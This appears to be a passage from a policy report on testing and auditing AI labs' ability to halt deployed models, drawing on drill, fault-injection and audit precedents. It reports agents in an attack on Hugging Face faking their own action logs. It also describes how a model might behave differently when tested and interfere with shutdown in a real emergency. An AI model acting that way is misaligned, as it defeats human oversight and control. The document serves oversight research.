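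The words "or attempted to" make the requirement easy to meet. A firm whose software missed the halt message can still comply by telling the exchange which message it missed and, if it knows, why. This leniency gives firms less reason to hide a failure. But the exchange relies on the firms' own accounts, and the rule does not require it to publish them. Real halts provide better evidence. The mechanism stopped trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group concluded that it had worked as intended. Those halts came before the annual duty, so they can't show whether the duty helps.

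An EU regulation of 2017 on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, requires each firm that trades by computer program to have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every market it uses. The regulation does not define "immediately" in seconds. As part of a yearly assessment of its systems, the firm must test whether its controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy message traffic, such as twice the largest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. These stress tests must not affect the firm's live systems, so they most closely resemble a rehearsal on a test system. A national regulator can ask for details of the testing, but the firm judges its own results, and the regulation creates no public record of failures.

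The United States tests nuclear emergency plans more strictly. Under the rules in force in 2025, each nuclear power plant held a full exercise every two years. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) evaluated the plant's staff, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluated the state and local authorities who would have to warn or evacuate people nearby.

The evaluators had definite criteria. Plant staff had 15 minutes to classify an emergency once they had the information to do so, and another 15 minutes to notify the authorities. The NRC tracked how often they classified, notified and recommended protective action accurately and on time, and a plant that fell below 90% over two years could expect closer inspection. FEMA sorted failures by seriousness. If a failure cast doubt on whether the plan could protect the public, the authorities had to correct it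 and demonstrate the correction within 120 days.

In 1988 an NRC licensing board ruled that a 1986 exercise under this system had exposed fundamental flaws in the emergency plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island. Its owner had to go through another exercise before the plant received a full operating licence. Both agencies publish results, so a resident can look up how a local exercise went.

Still, a nuclear exercise mostly tests people. Operators typically respond to a simulated accident in a training copy of the control room while the real reactor keeps running, and they usually know the date in advance. American stock exchanges run their tests while the markets are closed. None of the three systems makes anyone halt a live service without warning, so a regulator that required this of an AI lab would go further than these precedents. It could adopt the nuclear system's time limits,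 published failures and compulsory repeats without requiring an unannounced halt.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a lab held an unannounced full halt every quarter and passed all four in a year. By the formula for clean runs, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

A halt that failed half the time would still pass all four quarterly drills in a year about 6% of the time. Even after five years of successful quarterly drills, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate would be about 14%. Counting successful full drills is therefore unlikely to establish that a halt is highly reliable.

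Engineers test safety equipment in chemical plants to find hidden faults. An emergency valve that nobody uses can seize up, and nobody will know until the next test or emergency. Regular *proof tests* limit how long such a fault can last.

Let *λ* be the average number of hidden faults that arise in a year and *T* the time between tests in years. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, *T*/2. If every test finds the fault and staff repair it at once, the share of time for which the equipment would not work is roughly

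average unavailability ≈ *λT*/2.

A lab's shutdown procedure can develop hidden faults too. For example, someone might change a password that the shutdown script needs, or start running the model in a new region and forget to add it to the inventory. The table is based on an assumed rate of one such fault every two years, so *λ* = 0.5 per year.

| Time between drills | Approximation, *λT*/2 | Exact figure |
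|---|---|---|
| One year | 25% | 21% |
| Three months | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| One month | 2.1% | 2.1% |

With yearly drills, the shutdown mechanism would be broken about a fifth of the time without anyone knowing. Monthly drills would cut that to about 2%.

The approximation overstates the yearly figure because it treats the chance of a broken halt as rising in a straight line, from zero just after one drill to 50% just before the next. A halt that is already broken can't break again, so the line should flatten as the year goes on. The true chance at time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*), which reaches only 39% after a year. Averaging it over the whole interval gives

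1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*),

or 21% for yearly drills. When drills are a month apart, a second fault before the next drill is so unlikely that the two calculations agree.

The value of *λ* is a guess, since no lab has published how often its shutdown procedure develops faults. One fault every two years may be optimistic for a serving system that engineers change constantly. At one fault every three months, the procedure would be broken about 15% of the time, even with monthly drills. Another reason for labs to publish failed drills as well as successful ones is that outsiders could then estimate the real rate.

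The formula also assumes that each drill can find every fault, which weaker drills can't. Suppose monthly partial halts would reveal four-fifths of the faults and only a full halt would reveal the rest. At the original rate of one fault every two years, monthly partial halts and a yearly full halt would leave the system out of order about 6% of the time. If the lab never held a full halt, the faults that partial halts miss would accumulate, and after five years there would be a 39% chance that the system had at least one fault that would go unnoticed until an emergency. Chemical plants often combine partial and full tests of an emergency valve, moving it part of the way while the plant is running to check that it hasn't stuck, and closing it fully when the plant is shut for maintenance.

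### What a credible drill would look like

A lab that wanted outsiders to believe its drills would have to give up control of several things it would normally decide for itself.

The lab and an outside inspector would first agree in writing on the scope of the drills, listing the models, every cloud and product through which customers reach them, and any copies the drills would not cover. They would also set a maximum time to halt and the number of drills to hold that year. Otherwise, the lab could hold ten drills and report only the three that succeeded.

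The inspector would then choose the time, preferably at random and including nights and weekends. American guidance on nuclear exercises recommended in 1980 that some be unannounced and that some begin in the evening or before dawn. A lab needs to be able to refuse a drill if it is dealing with a real emergency, but the published record should include every refusal, because otherwise a lab that was not ready could keep postponing.

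The timing also has to be independent. Outside testers would use ordinary accounts on every listed route and measure the time from when the inspector's order reached the person on duty to the last genuine answer any of them received. A company's status page can't replace these measurements, since Anthropic's probably reported the June suspension too early. Testers should keep sending requests for perhaps half an hour after the last answer, in case software restarts the model automatically. They should also time the restoration and check that the right version has come back.

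The lab would hand over its raw logs the same day, before anyone had summarised them. The testers know exactly what requests they sent and when, so if any are missing from the logs, the logs are incomplete. The logs may still leave questions that only an auditor with access to the lab's staff and systems could settle. Later drills could be harder, with the inspector disabling part of the system first.

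Finally, the lab would publish the results whether it passed or failed. A useful notice would give the time to halt for each route, any remaining copies that testers found, the cause of each failure and the date it was fixed. The lab could withhold details that would help an attacker until it had fixed the fault. After a serious failure, it would repeat the drill by a fixed deadline, as FEMA required of local authorities.

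### Do live drills harm customers?

A live drill takes a working service away from people who have done nothing wrong. This is a serious objection because some customers use these models in work where an interruption could hurt someone, and a botched restoration could turn a short drill into a long outage.

Drills would disrupt most customers very little. Four half-hour halts a year come to two hours, or about 0.02% of the year, while a 99.9% availability guarantee allows almost nine hours of downtime. The lab can also offer another model during the drill, as Anthropic did in June. The drill would then test whether the substitute can carry the extra load, which the lab would need to know in a real halt.

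O'Brien and colleagues advise labs to establish in their customer contracts that labs may restrict a model, and to agree on fallback options with customers before any interruption. These preparations are meant for emergencies but would work equally well for drills. A lab could tell customers that a drill will take place within the next three months without revealing the date to them or to its own operators.

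A lab could exempt customers in safety-critical work from a drill. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a developer limits how often people can use a model but exempts emergency services and energy companies that it has approved beforehand. If a drill had the same exemptions, it would be no evidence that the lab could stop the copies serving those customers. The lab would have to test those copies separately, perhaps one customer at a time with a substitute already running.

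Some customers may still insist they can't lose the model for half an hour, even with a substitute and months of notice. A lab should want to find this out early, because such customers are already exposed to ordinary outages, which come without notice, and because the lab would face heavy pressure not to halt the model in an emergency.

The objection does count against holding full halts very often or starting with one. Before it interrupts anybody, a lab can find the easier faults by talking through the procedure in a meeting and trying it on a test system. It could then halt a different twelfth of its traffic each month and all of it once a year. If each halt lasted half an hour, a typical customer would lose the model for about an hour a year.

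## Fault injection: testing a halt when other things have failed

Even an unannounced drill usually takes place while the rest of the lab is working normally, which may not be true in an emergency. The overall chance that a halt fails is an average over all the conditions in which the lab might have to carry it out:

P(halt fails) = Σ P(condition) × P(halt fails | condition)

Suppose a halt always works when all other systems are working, but fails half the time when the control plane is unreachable. If the control plane is unreachable in one emergency in five, the halt will fail in 10% of emergencies. The lab could hold a thousand ordinary drills without seeing a failure, because the other systems are working during those drills.

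*Fault injection* means deliberately breaking part of a system to see whether the rest still works. Engineers mostly use it to check whether a service keeps running, so testers would have to adapt it to check whether a model stays halted.

### How Netflix breaks its own service

The best-known form of fault injection comes from Netflix. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen Netflix servers during working hours. The paper defines *chaos engineering* as experimenting on a system spread over many computers to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions. In each experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal behaviour, predict that it will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group, inject a fault into the experimental group, and look for a difference between the two.

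Netflix's main measure is the number of people who start watching a video each second, which rises and falls predictably over a day. One of its examples is the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, even if they have to find their place again.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) explains how Netflix tests such predictions on real customers. Software randomly assigns 1% of users to an experimental group and 1% to a control group, and gives each group its own small set of servers. It then makes all the experimental group's requests to the bookmarks service fail. A monitor counts successful and failed video starts every second, and the software ends the experiment early if customers are suffering too much. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect at most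 5% of a region's traffic.

The published results are modest. Netflix's automated experiments found several time limits that engineers had set wrongly and some services that mattered more to the business than their owners had intended. Basiri and colleagues don't report how many experiments found nothing. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that discussed experiments on live systems, although running such experiments is one of the method's main principles.

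### Google's staged earthquake

Google's engineers founded a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. It is a large *game day*, a drill on real systems in which staff must respond to a staged failure. The organisers deliberately keep some key experts and managers from taking part, so the drill tests the loss of key people as well as the failure of machines.

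*Weathering the Unexpected*, published in Communications of the ACM, describes an exercise that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California. The organisers took down a data centre and disconnected the headquarters. Some teams had planned to move their services to their office workstations, which were now unreachable too. Login systems then failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations. An approvals system moved successfully to another site, but everyone who could approve anything or appoint other approvers was at headquarters.

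Google's emergency phone plan also failed. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next, more than 100 people found the right call, and Google discovered that the line could hold only 40. A tabletop drill would probably have missed these problems, because everyone in the room would have said they would join the call.

### Turning the experiment on a halt

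Netflix wants its service to keep running through a fault, while a lab testing a halt wants the model to stop despite one. These aims conflict because the automatic restarts that keep a service running can also bring back a halted model. Netflix's engineers now routinely design services to withstand the loss of individual servers. If a lab has done this equally well, its model will be hard to stop one server at a time.

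To adapt the method, testers could set aside two small groups of replicas, one experimental and one control, each serving 1% of traffic. They would measure the time from the order to halt until the last genuine answer, and might predict that both groups stop within five minutes. The testers would cut the experimental group's connection to the control plane and then order both groups to halt. If only the control group stopped, the fault would have prevented the halt. If neither stopped, the lab would have a more basic problem, since the halt would have failed even without the fault.

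A failed halt does little harm in such a test, because the model keeps serving customers as it did before. The greater danger is that the halt spreads to the other 98% of traffic, so the automatic stop should monitor that traffic and end the experiment if customers there start getting errors.

The table lists seven faults that could cause a halt or rollback to fail. Testers would have to stage some of them on more than 1% of traffic.

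| Fault | How to stage it | What a pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane unreachable | Block the connection between the operators' tools and the replicas | Staff stop the replicas by a separate route, or the replicas stop themselves after a set time without contact |
| Credentials revoked | Cancel the shutdown script's access and disable the usual login system | Staff use emergency credentials that don't depend on that system, and a log records their use |
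| Cloud partner not responding | Ask the partner's usual contacts to ignore the lab | The lab cuts off the partner's copy itself, or reaches someone else who can, within the time limit |
| One region misses the command | Block the command to that region without telling the operators | Staff find the region unaided, stop it, and only then announce that the halt is complete |
| Automatic scaling restarts servers | After the halt, raise demand or crash a machine so that the software wants replacements | No replica of the halted model starts |
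| Responsible person unavailable | Bar that person from the drill | A deputy gives the order within the time limit |
| Previous version will not load | Make the stored copy unreadable | The current version stops anyway, and customers get another tested model or an error |

OpenAI has experienced the first of these faults. On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software overwhelmed the Kubernetes control plane in most of its large clusters, according to the postmortem quoted by Willison (2024). OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) reports that all its services were down or badly degraded from 3:16 to 7:38 pm Pacific Time. Pan, who writes a software blog, explains that engineers needed working systems to repair the broken ones, and that OpenAI planned to add fault-injection tests and emergency access. An outsider could reasonably ask whether any of those tests involved stopping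 a model.

Labs must decide whether replicas should stop themselves when they lose contact with the control plane. If they do, a halt can work even when no command gets through, but a long outage will also make the model unavailable to customers. A compromise is to give each replica renewable permission to run for an hour at a time. Replicas that had just renewed their permission would then keep running through a brief outage, and any replica that lost contact would stop within an hour.

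### Knight Capital's eighth server

A rollback can also fail because the previous version loads correctly but turns out to be worse. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, the trading firm whose losses O'Brien and colleagues cite as a reason for speed. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the details. Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

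Knight's order router, which ran on eight servers, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July the firm installed new code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to orders) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

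When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Power Peg used a counter to detect when an order was complete. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 and had not tested Power Peg afterwards, so the eighth server kept sending orders when it should have stopped. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

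Staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so those servers started Power Peg too, which spread the fault from one server to all eight. Disconnecting the router would have stopped new orders, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting it when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market.

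Two injected faults might have exposed the danger beforehand. Testers could have used a test system disconnected from the exchanges, left one server out of the update to see whether anyone noticed, and then asked staff to roll back the other seven. An AI lab could make a similar mistake by restoring old weights but leaving in place filters or tool permissions designed for the new version.

Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A lab could likewise pass a review of its shutdown controls without considering what would happen if other systems failed.

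### Facebook's missing network

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command meant to assess spare capacity disconnected all of Facebook's data centres, according to Facebook (2021). A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. The servers that direct users to Facebook's sites then withdrew from the internet's routing system, as they were programmed to do if they lost contact with the data centres. The failure also cut off the network that engineers needed to make repairs. According to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), the outage lasted about six hours.

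Engineers could not reach the data centres through either the normal network or the separate emergency one. Many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate had also failed. Facebook sent people to the buildings, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

The company had prepared for large failures with "storm" drills, in which it took services, data centres and entire regions offline. The drills helped it restart everything without a second collapse, but it had never simulated the loss of the whole network between its data centres.

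If an AI lab lost its network as Facebook did, it might be unable to send an order to halt a model, yet outsiders could think a halt had succeeded. *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, says it looked as if someone had "pulled the cables" from Facebook's data centres. Some of the unreachable servers were still working, and Facebook's services came back when the network did. A model that had stopped answering only because of the network would presumably come back too. Testers should therefore order a halt while the network is down and check that the model stays off after the network returns.

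Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since run harsher tests. Its *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes cutting power to entire data-centre regions without taking protective steps beforehand. Meta began with regions not yet in use and replicas of live ones, moved on to its newest and smallest live regions, and finally switched off large ones that held AI workloads.

While preparing for these tests, Meta found that the signal to shut down services also shut down the control-plane software coordinating the shutdown, so some services never received the signal and kept running. Meta fixed this by letting the control plane ignore shutdown signals related to power loss. A lab that adopted the same fix would have to make sure that no copy of the model was among the programs allowed to ignore those signals.

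### Code that runs only when something breaks

The backup routes for a halt, like all error-handling code, run only when something else has gone wrong, so ordinary use rarely tests them. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues measured how much damage such code can do. They studied 198 serious failures, sampled at random from the bug reports of five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected all or most users.

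In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected a minor error and then handled it wrongly. In 35%, the mistake was trivial. The error-handling code might only log the error, shut down the whole system over a minor problem, or contain nothing but a programmer's reminder to finish it later. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty code would have exposed the mistake. Simple tests could therefore have caught 58% of the catastrophic failures.

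One of the unfinished error handlers left programs running after the software that managed them restarted. A user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 machines to try to kill the programs. If they had been replicas of a halted model, each would have been a residual copy.

Of the 198 failures, 98% could occur on three machines or fewer, so a small test system may be good at finding faults in the logic of a halt. However, 77% of the failures needed more than one triggering event, and in most of those the order of events mattered. Yuan and colleagues suggest that random fault injection may be less effective than starting from the error-handling code and designing a test that forces it to run. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) presents a tool for injecting errors into running Java programs for this purpose. An outsider using Yuan's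 approach would need someone who could read the lab's source code.

The 92% figure describes the causes of catastrophic failures, so it does not mean that 92% of error-handling code is faulty. Also, 21 of the 48 cases came from one database, HBase, and a lab's serving software might fail differently.

A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Google had released new code region by region, but the part that later failed never ran during the release, because only a certain kind of policy change triggered it. When such a change arrived, it contained blank fields that the code could not handle properly. Google's systems copied the data worldwide within seconds and the software crashed everywhere, according to the report that Willison (2025) quotes.

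This code had an off switch, which Google called a "red-button" in the report reproduced by Ventrata. Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes, but needed about 25 minutes to get the switch ready and about 40 to apply it everywhere, according to BTW Media's *One policy, every region*. The largest region remained impaired for up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

The outage also produced two other faults from the list. Google's control planes could not authorise any requests, as ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) explains, and customers had trouble getting information from Google. GitLab's *Incident Review* records attempts to reach Google's support staff before the status page showed the problem. A lab that tests one fault at a time would not learn whether it could halt a model when several faults occur together.

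### Letting an outsider choose the faults

Even an honest lab, if it chooses which faults to inject, will tend to choose ones it has prepared for, because those are the ones its engineers have thought of. If an outsider chooses from a list of faults and reveals the choice only when the test begins, the lab has to prepare for every fault on the list.

The outsider should also ask the lab to write down its prediction before each test. If the halt succeeds but takes forty minutes instead of the predicted five, the lab has misunderstood its own system and may be wrong about faults that nobody has tested.

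Choosing what to test is harder when faults can be combined. Seven faults form 21 pairs, or 42 sequences if order matters. If exactly one sequence prevents the halt, an outsider who picks five at random has only a 12% chance of finding it. But at half an hour each, all 42 would take 21 hours on a test system. The outsider could try every sequence there, then repeat on the live system only the few that gave worrying or surprising results.

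Some faults are too dangerous to inject into a live system. Google's exercises have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. *Dropbox*, an article about the file-storage company's attempt to unplug a data centre, reports that staff cut the first trial short because it affected the service worldwide. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in 2011 because one of its trading desks was still using data from a weekend recovery test when the market opened on Monday.

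As with drills, a lab needs the right to refuse a fault injection test, but refusing should count against it. Google lets a service skip a test it is known to be unable to pass, but treats the service as having already failed. A service can't skip a test by claiming that it would pass. If an AI lab followed the same rule, an outsider could see from its list of exemptions where the halt was weakest, without any interruption to customers.

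### What the chosen faults leave out

Even a long list of faults to test will omit some. In one Netflix experiment, engineers made a service return errors, and the rest of the system kept working. In a later incident, none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs used to find them. The experiment had not covered this failure because the testing tool could imitate only one kind of error at each point.

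Labs can add each new failure to the list, but a list based only on a lab's own incidents will leave out failures the lab hasn't had yet. The SEC criticised Knight for responding to earlier trading errors with changes that would prevent only the exact same problem. An outsider can also draw on other companies' postmortems, so that somebody tests how a network outage would affect a halt before the lab has one.

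Fault injection also reveals little about a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. This limitation hardly matters if the halt cuts power to every machine running the model, because nothing the model outputs can keep those machines on. But a model with credentials or tools that could affect the shutdown, as an agent might have, could leave the controls alone in every drill and interfere with them in a real emergency. Repeating the drills would not help much if the model could recognise each one.

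## Audits by people allowed inside the lab

An outsider who picks the faults for a halt test still has to know which systems could be broken, and the lab holds that information. An auditor gets access to the lab by agreement or under a law, and can read logs and server configurations, question staff, and examine contracts. After the Fable 5 withdrawal, an auditor could have determined whether Anthropic had dismantled the replicas or only blocked access to them, since Willison's error message didn't show which had happened.

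A lab often needs other companies to act to halt a model, so its contracts with them matter. If a cloud partner's contract doesn't cover withdrawal requests at night, the lab's promise to halt everywhere within an hour depends partly on the partner's goodwill. Probing the API would not reveal this, and a drill might not either if someone had warned the partner to expect it.

### What an auditor's opinion means

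Auditors of computer systems distinguish between checking that a control is well designed and checking that it worked. SOC 2, a widely used American standard for auditing service companies, has a report for each. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on the design of the controls on a single date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. Suppose a lab requires two people to approve restarting a halted model. For Type 1, the auditor would check that the software demands two approvals. For Type 2, the auditor would also check a sample of the year's restarts to see whether each had both approvals.

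Halts are hard to audit this way because they are rare. If the lab halted no models all year, the auditor has no records to sample and can vouch only for the design of the halt procedure. Drills produce records the auditor can examine.

Auditors can also offer two levels of assurance under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts. An auditor giving *reasonable assurance* gathers enough evidence to state directly that, for example, the lab's halt controls worked throughout the year. An auditor giving *limited assurance* does less testing and reports only finding nothing to suggest that the controls failed. A customer could easily mistake the second statement for the first.

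*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders should examine AI companies, reports that some leading AI developers already commission SOC 2 audits. SOC 2 has criteria for availability, which concern keeping a service running, but none for withdrawing an AI model from every customer.

### Auditing a halt, step by step

An auditor checks a warehouse's stock by counting the goods and comparing the count with invoices. An audit of a lab's ability to halt a model could work in much the same way, with copies of the model in place of goods. For example, a lab might claim that at any time during the year it could have stopped a certain model within 15 minutes, for all customers, on its own API and two partner clouds.

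The auditor first asks for an inventory of every place the model runs or its weights are stored, including places the lab's claim doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines the best-known product and misses riskier versions elsewhere. Their examples include previews for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and weights transferred to a data centre that a customer controls. The auditor should see all of these before agreeing to let the lab exclude any.

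The auditor next compares the inventory with records that the lab did not write for the audit. Suppose the inventory lists 400 servers on one partner cloud, each with eight chips running around the clock. That comes to 400 × 8 × 24 = 76,800 chip-hours a day. If the cloud company's bill shows 81,600, the extra 4,800 is what another 25 such servers would use. Those servers may be doing unrelated research or running a deployment that somebody forgot, so the auditor has to find out what each one ran.

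The auditor can also compare the inventory with logs of access to the weights. A server has to load the weights before it can answer anyone, so each load that the lab's storage system recorded should match a server in the inventory. The auditor should look for each server in the inventory to check that the list is accurate, and should also start from the bills and logs, because only that second check can reveal servers missing from the list. However, a partner that keeps its own copy of the weights may never appear in the lab's storage log. A lab that owns its data centre has no cloud bill, so the auditor would need its chip purchases and electricity records.

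The auditor should then separately interview the people who can order a halt and those who would carry it out. Everyone should get the same questions, such as who decides if the chief executive is unreachable and which cloud partner they would call first. The auditor can then compare their answers with the list of accounts that have permission to stop the servers. The auditor might find a deputy who has the authority but no working login, which neither the written policy nor the software configuration would reveal alone.

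The auditor also watches a drill, preferably a live one at a time the auditor chose, and uses it to check the earlier steps. Each server in the inventory should stop, and the lab needs to explain any chip that is still busy afterwards.

Past incidents show how the lab behaves when nobody has arranged a test. The auditor would read the records of every full withdrawal and a random sample of smaller events, such as rollbacks. If the lab carried out 120 rollbacks in the year and six went badly, an auditor who examined 30 at random would have a 17% chance of seeing none of the six. The auditor has to draw the sample from the raw change log, because a list that staff prepared might leave out embarrassing cases.

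Finally, the auditor reports the exceptions in detail, for example that 22 of 24 routes stopped within 15 minutes, one took three hours, and the lab did not let the auditor test the last. A customer would learn little if the auditor wrote only that "the lab's controls were effective, with minor exceptions."

### How much assurance to buy

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The cost figures are their own loose estimates.

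| Level | Duration and cost | Main access | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system through its API, a little internal information, the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, records of computing use, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
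| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring; tampered chips |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, short-notice inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. In January 2026 they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

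The halt audit described above is roughly a level 2 audit. At level 1, the auditor would mostly have to accept the lab's inventory, which would leave the hardest part of the claim untested. Auditors would expect to catch small hidden inference jobs, such as a single remaining copy of the model, only at level 4. So an auditor can already find copies that an honest lab has lost track of, but can't yet rule out copies that a dishonest lab is hiding.

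### What outside assessors have tested so far

AI companies do let outsiders in, but mostly for purposes other than verifying that a model can be halted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, describes three ways its members use outside assessors. Assessors may confirm the developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or provide expertise and staff that the developer lacks. The first two would work well for verifying a halt, since an assessor could repeat the lab's last drill or send independent probes during the next one. The third, such as helping to plan a drill, would help the lab but give outsiders little independent evidence.

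The Forum's account covers what models can do and how well safeguards work, but not broader auditing. It acknowledges that a reviewer who reads documents learns how a company intended its safeguards to work, but little about how they perform under stress. In one such review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted version of Anthropic's case and found its evidence generally clear, though some places needed more analysis. A similar review of a shutdown plan could find a missing step, but not an expired password in a script.

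No published outside assessment appears to have tested whether a lab can halt a deployed model. Brundage and colleagues' survey of the field describes assessors who look for dangerous capabilities, deceptive tendencies and weak safeguards, usually in one model at a time. Brundage and colleagues think outsiders verify few claims partly because companies make few that are specific enough to verify. A promise to stop a named model on named clouds within 15 minutes would be specific enough.

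### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is the best public record of what outsiders can do inside a lab after something has gone wrong. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for free.

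OpenAI had planned only the first two-day visit, but the later ones gave the investigators much more material. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board where the agents coordinated.

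To check how complete this collection was, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the collected agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor checking a halt could likewise pick 100 random entries from a cloud bill and look for each one in the lab's inventory.

OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour during a fixed period. The investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the planned repairs. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves.

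They also could not query the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". OpenAI was in effect claiming to have halted a model that had just taken part in a serious attack. Three capable outsiders were inside the lab, but their job did not include checking that claim.

Even the records the investigators received were not fully reliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked some of their own actions, so the record showed one command while a different one ran. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor checking whether an agent has stopped should therefore prefer records the agent could not alter, such as a cloud company's bills.

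The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors that they did not catch for some time. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had presented a misleading picture.

METR wants future investigators to have deeper access, including the ability to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder. That would help explain why a model misbehaved. Investigators would need serving logs and weight storage records to confirm that the model has stopped running.

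### Audits required by law

OpenAI invited its investigators and set the terms, but from 2028 the largest developers will have to admit auditors under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed the act in July 2026, making Illinois the first US state to require yearly independent audits of these companies (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

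The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The signed report must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

Whether the audit covers the ability to halt a model depends on the developer. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law on safety frameworks, which lists ten topics that a framework must address. One is how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, but none is the ability to halt or roll back a model. Developers must comply with their own frameworks, so the auditor would check a lab's promise to stop a model within 15 minutes, and the lab would have an easier audit if it promised nothing. The law gives the auditor a right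 to materials but no explicit right to demand a drill.

The audit requirement has two other weaknesses. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a lab with efficient enough training methods could deploy a leading model without being audited. The penalty for a first violation, such as skipping the audit, is at most $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost. Later violations can cost up to $3 million each.

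California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve private *independent verification organisations* to assess developers' systems against plans that the state had accepted. An early version of the bill offered developers who passed a defence in some lawsuits. Verifiers would test whether a developer could halt a deployed model only if their plans included that test, and developers would have a reason to prefer verifiers whose plans left it out.

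### Evaluators who stay

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower progress in AI capabilities and for evaluators who would work inside the companies. Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026), whereas an annual auditor leaves when the report is finished. Amodei conceded that although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the evaluator arrangement.

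Progress since then has mostly consisted of commitments and principles. Some companies have published principles for outside assessment. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes the access that companies have promised as similar to an employee's and covering training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo wants evaluators to verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims and publish the results. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

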